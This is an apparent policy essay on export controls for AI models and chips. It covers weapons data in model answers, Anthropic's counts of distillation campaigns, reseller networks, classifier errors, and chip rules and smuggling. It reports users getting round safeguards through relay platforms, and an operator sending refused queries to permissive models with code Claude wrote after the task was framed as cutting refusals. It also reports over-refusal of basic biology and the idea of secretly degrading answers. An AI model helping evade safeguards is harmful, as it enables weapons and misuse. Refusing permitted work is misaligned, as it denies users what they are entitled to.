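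Models learn largely from public material, but they can combine scattered facts, or reason beyond them, and arrive at a design that nobody has published. A model trained only on general physics, product manuals and academic papers can therefore produce controlled data. The government made a similar argument about Howard Morland's article in the *Progressive* case. The ITAR and the EAR both exclude published information, but those exclusions do not necessarily cover a model's answers. A private answer to one user is not itself a publication, and the ITAR exclusion is narrower than the EAR one, since it covers only listed channels such as bookshops and libraries.

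The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers with help from an expert who had worked on ITAR classifications for the State Department. The testers used plain questions and no jailbreaks, and every model produced information that probably counted as controlled technical data for at least one category of weapon. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. This gap matters legally as well as practically, because a plausible but wrong design is not information anyone needs to make a weapon.

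Real use is better evidence of the problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user in China who had Claude help draft a specification for aiming and timing an anti-torpedo weapon, along with a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. Another user in China built about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic banned the accounts after Claude had done the work.

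It is less certain that Anthropic exported anything in these cases. A foreign engineer who designs a radar with American drafting software has not received the design from the software's maker. A model contributes far more of the engineering than drafting software does, but the anti-torpedo user also contributed a good deal by revising the proposal over many drafts. A court might have to determine how much of the controlled information came from the user and how much from the model. When the essay appeared, neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative guidance on answers from AI models.

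Full compliance looks impossible at present. For every answer, a company would have to decide whether the content falls under either set of rules, whether anyone has already published it, and where the user is and what nationality they hold. Deciding whether the rules cover the content can take an expert hours, and users can lie about their location and nationality. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be illegal to give to a Russian in Russia. The company could instead refuse every question that comes near a controlled subject, but those subjects include much of aerospace, electronics and advanced manufacturing.

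The essay recommends strict rules for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest, taking account of what foreign models can produce. Companies can more easily manage the risk from their own foreign employees, who may use internal models with fewer safeguards. Defence contractors and universities already handle similar risks by screening staff, limiting access and keeping logs.

### Counting the distillers

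Even when a company limits individual answers, others can still copy much of its model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on those answers. OpenAI began drawing attention to distillation early in 2025. Anthropic has since published the most detailed counts of exchanges, each consisting of one prompt and its answer, in its February and September 2026 disclosures and in a June letter to US lawmakers that Lawfare described.

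| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | (as above) |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | (as above) |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
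| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 on the busiest days |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the rows cannot be added to get a total. The larger numbers in the later rows do not prove that distillation grew, because Anthropic also got better at finding it.

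Alibaba's traffic should have been easy to notice, since at its peak the operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot's operation was much less conspicuous. Over ten days it sent almost 300,000 requests through its 5,380 accounts, which is fewer than six per account each day and less than many ordinary customers send. To catch an operation like that, a company has to link the accounts through shared payment methods, timing or repeated prompts.

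Almost all the counts come from Anthropic's own records. The company competes with the firms it accuses and supports the chip export controls that it says these campaigns undermine. In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the main accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory names six Chinese companies and lists models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic among their targets. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI development.

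The advisory's chronology doesn't adequately support that stronger claim. The agencies write that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by distilling American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after DeepSeek had released R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but even then some of the dates must be wrong.

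China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself, but objects to the use of fake accounts and stolen payment cards and to breaches of terms of service. The ministry's reported reply did not address these objections.

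DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime as well.

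Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, but nobody knows how large the gap would be without distillation. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected answers hardly mention those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Filtering dangerous answers therefore does little to stop distillation from spreading dangerous abilities, and the distilled model also lacks the original's safeguards.

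### Transfer stations

Distillers and ordinary users in banned countries often get access from the same resellers, known as "transfer stations". They open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or use login keys stolen from real customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with its other customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect. When Anthropic closed one group of accounts serving Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

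Some companies get Claude's answers through other people's queries. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company, and Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot presented Claude's answers as its own model's. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage to track a single person. Anthropic's ban was meant to exclude such users, but this one apparently did not know they were using Claude.

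Resellers also help scientists get around the bans. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible. The company traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. It banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days.

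Models released only to vetted users seem to have leaked less. By September Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. That is encouraging, but only a few hundred organisations had access, and the company can only report attempts it noticed. Strong safeguards on a public model also helped somewhat. Zhipu tried to distil Fable 5's hacking abilities, gave up, and moved to an older Claude model and a rival's model that it thought had weaker safeguards. But the three US agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, so the safeguards did not protect the model's abilities in general.

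### Legitimate users turned away

Public evidence about wrongly blocked users consists mostly of complaints. Anthropic warns security professionals that they may get some refusals even for approved work, but gives no rate. It did publish test results for the nuclear-content classifier, but not the classifier's error rate in live use.

After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more programming tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests. Some people can solve the problem quickly by getting verified. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved that afternoon. By October, though, high demand had pushed Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access past the two-week target.

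Classifiers also miss some worrying work. Two researchers on state-supported programmes used Claude to redesign toxins, and the classifier largely didn't interfere because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons. The projects could have led to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic concluded that no classifier could reliably tell such cases apart and that only vetted users should have access to the strongest biological abilities. Vetting would help, but it is easier to establish who a scientist is than what a government will do with the results, and chemical weapons inspectors have the same trouble proving purpose.

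The US agencies advise companies to "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected distillers, which could make wrongful restrictions harder to detect. Customers who get a refusal can complain, but those the company wrongly suspects would get worse answers without being told.

### Private rules

The main advantage of private control is speed. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview as soon as it judged the model too dangerous to release, and it rewrote the conditions of access six months later. The United States took more than eight years to put the Wassenaar entries on intrusion software into force. A developer can also adjust a classifier after a mistake and, unlike a customs officer, can see how people use the product.

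The company that vets the users also earns money from them. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in June, then opened applications, with a target of processing those for the lowest tier in two days. Better safeguards may justify much of that expansion, but an outsider cannot tell how much of it was due to safety evidence and how much to demand from paying customers.

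Selective access also gives AI companies power over the security industry, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic sells its own security product, which can scan a customer's code with Mythos 5, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Some firms applying for access therefore compete with Anthropic.

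An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can try again after seven days but has no independent body to appeal to. The company may also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Daniel Bernstein could challenge the encryption rules in court under the First Amendment, but that amendment restricts only the government, so a tester who loses access to a private company's model has little to rely on beyond the contract.

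A company also cannot bind its rivals. In the 1980s, Iraq's buyers took their orders to countries with shorter control lists. Similarly, after the bans, the operator of the biology platform changed it so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator had described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals.

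## Controls on the chips that train and run models

A developer can withhold a dangerous model but cannot stop a competitor from training a similar one. A government might be able to do so by restricting access to chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a competitor that cannot get them has to wait or make do with less.

### Few makers, large buildings

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced chips used for AI. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Licensing officials therefore deal with few companies. The chips travel as freight and go into buildings that are hard to hide.

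Outsiders can learn a good deal about those buildings from satellite images. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied images of a campus in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. They estimated how much power each building could use from the type, size and number of its cooling units. One zone had so few cooling towers that it probably held no powerful AI chips. In another image, coloured "ghosts" around the fans showed they were turning, so the building was probably in use. But the images cannot show which chips are inside or who is using them.

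### The rules since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced controls on advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. China was the main target. A year later BIS adjusted the performance limits and exempted some chips for consumer products. It also began requiring a licence to send controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and to more chipmaking equipment.

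The rules rate a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP). This is roughly the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened the controls. BIS had by default refused licences to export such chips to China. It now judges applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a set limit. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

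Congress may soon tighten these controls again. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding several chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the bills would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is the generation after the H200.

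### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could often rent them. If a Malaysian company bought chips for a data centre in Malaysia, a Chinese customer could send it data over the internet and get back a trained model, without any chip going to China or to a Chinese owner. BIS had asked for public comments on this risk in October 2023, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

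The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide each application on its merits.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 760 of them would take about four months to do as many operations as it took to train DeepSeek's V3, but more than ten years to do 10²⁶, the threshold in the 2025 rule on model weights. A Chinese company renting just below the limit could therefore train a good model by 2024 standards, but not a leading one today.

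The rule adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting a training run between them. Running a finished model is easier to split, because each copy can work alone. BIS also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend things, because it considers these systems less of a threat. The exemption could be hard to police, since a company might use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night.

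Data centres have to keep checking who ultimately owns their customers after the chips arrive. Suppose a Norwegian company buys 5,000 H100s to serve European hospitals. A year later some of the hospitals leave, and a software firm in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 of the chips. If the firm's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, the Norwegian company needs a licence before it can rent them to the firm, even though the chips stay where they are.

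BIS requires exporters to get a licence for any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

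BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen that happen. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

### Why the licence is for the chip

BIS regulates deliveries of the chip and makes the planned rental a reason to require a licence, although requiring one for the rental itself would have been simpler. It does this because the 2018 export control law lets the government regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but does not explicitly mention remote access. BIS's own advisory opinions had put rented computing power outside its rules, and the new rule narrows that position without fully reversing it, according to the law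 firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS can also regulate chips already installed abroad, because its rules count a change in how someone uses an item as a transfer.

This approach is weakest against data centres that were already serving Chinese customers when the rule appeared. They have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of such earlier arrangements "contestable". The threat of restrictions should still work on operators that need new chips every few years, but it will matter much less to those that plan to rent out their current chips until they wear out.

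Tying the licence to the chip also leaves a gap. The rule does not appear to stop a data centre in Virginia from renting its chips to a company in Shanghai, because the chips stay in the United States.

The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap by letting BIS license remote access directly and punish violations. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The power would apply where use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Two senators had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy research institute IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

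The House version covers software and technology as well as goods, so it might give BIS the authority over API access that the agency seemed to lack when it ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

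### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the other way to evade the controls, and nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Prosecutions account for only a small part of that. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. According to prosecutors, others in the scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. At around $30,000 a chip, the whole scheme involved about 5,000 chips, less than 4% of the median estimate for one year.

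Some suspected cases are much larger. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips, according to Stan. The Information reported that ties between Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and a former Megaspeed executive had enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. Huang resigned in November 2026. The $7 billion may include legal sales, but it suggests a weakness in the system, because officials rely on sellers to question customers who may be worth billions to them.

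### What Chinese companies have instead

The campaign to replace Nvidia in China depends mainly on Huawei, which also runs the Inner Mongolia campus at Horinger. Cottier and Bye estimate that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones are operating there. Together they have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The campus is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

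That estimate has a wide range, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, because Epoch inferred the chips from Huawei's sales. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Two sites are a poor basis for comparing two countries, though, because one country may spread its chips across more sites than the other.

Total production is a better guide. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's main chip for the year has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. These figures leave out other Chinese chipmakers and any Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent.

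Export controls explain much of Huawei's shortfall. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the machines needed to make the densest chips, and Somala and Bye do not expect China to produce its own until after 2030. But Nvidia would probably lead even without the controls, since AMD, an American rival that can use TSMC, also sells far fewer AI chips.

Electricity and buildings are not China's main constraint. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the country's data centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States, but warns that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

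Chinese developers have complained of a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of Alibaba's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. Huawei's conduct supports these complaints, although companies that trail their rivals have an obvious reason to blame their equipment. In September Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

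Huawei's retreat also gives the US chip controls an advantage that the encryption rules lacked by 1999, when buyers could choose from many foreign products. Today, a data centre in Brazil that cannot get Nvidia chips has nowhere to buy comparable ones outside the control of the United States and its partners.

That advantage may not last. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). If each chip has half the performance of an H100, as Somala and Bye estimate for the Ascend 950, the site would roughly match Horinger's computing power. Hart also reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a licence. The controls may therefore be giving Huawei the customers it needs to improve.

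Chinese models have stayed much closer to American ones than the supply of chips would suggest. In *AI*, a commentary on the November measures, Parekh (2026) attributes this to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. More efficient training methods must also have helped. So far the controls have probably held back Chinese companies' best models less than they have limited how many customers those companies can serve and how many experiments they can run. If the November rule works, the effect on the best models should grow.

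### Chips and fissile material

Supporters of chip controls often compare chips to the uranium and plutonium in a bomb. Chips and fissile material are both hard to make, come from a few specialised plants and matter more than the theory, which is widely known. Governments can restrict both the product and the equipment used to make it. For chips, the equipment controls may last longer, since a chip is easier to smuggle into China than a lithography machine the size of a bus.

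But the civilian market for chips is far larger. Inspectors could account for nearly all of Iran's 60% enriched uranium, to the kilogram, because very few sites handled it. Nobody could track 6 million new Nvidia chips a year that closely. Inspectors can also infer something about uranium's purpose from its enrichment, since power stations do not need it at 60%, but a chip used to train a weapons model looks the same as one used to recommend products. One advantage of chips is that they can help with their own inspection. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are.

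Chips also go out of date. Plutonium made in 1960 still works in a bomb, but Nvidia's current chips do about two and a half times as much work as an H100 from 2022. A smuggled stock therefore loses much of its value within a few years, and a country has to continue smuggling to keep up. However, better training methods make old chips more useful, so BIS has to keep changing its limits.

Training a model has no equivalent of the minimum amount of material needed for a bomb. A company with half the chips it wants can often train the same model in about twice the time.

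The comparison fails most badly once training is over. Each bomb needs its own plutonium, but a developer can copy a finished model without limit, and restricting the chips that trained it does not restrict what people do with the copies. Someone who downloads a large open-weight model may need only one eight-chip server to run it, about a hundredth of the number of chips at which the November rule applies. Scarce chips can hold back a country's AI industry, but unlike scarce fissile material, they offer almost no protection against a small group using a model that someone else has trained and published.
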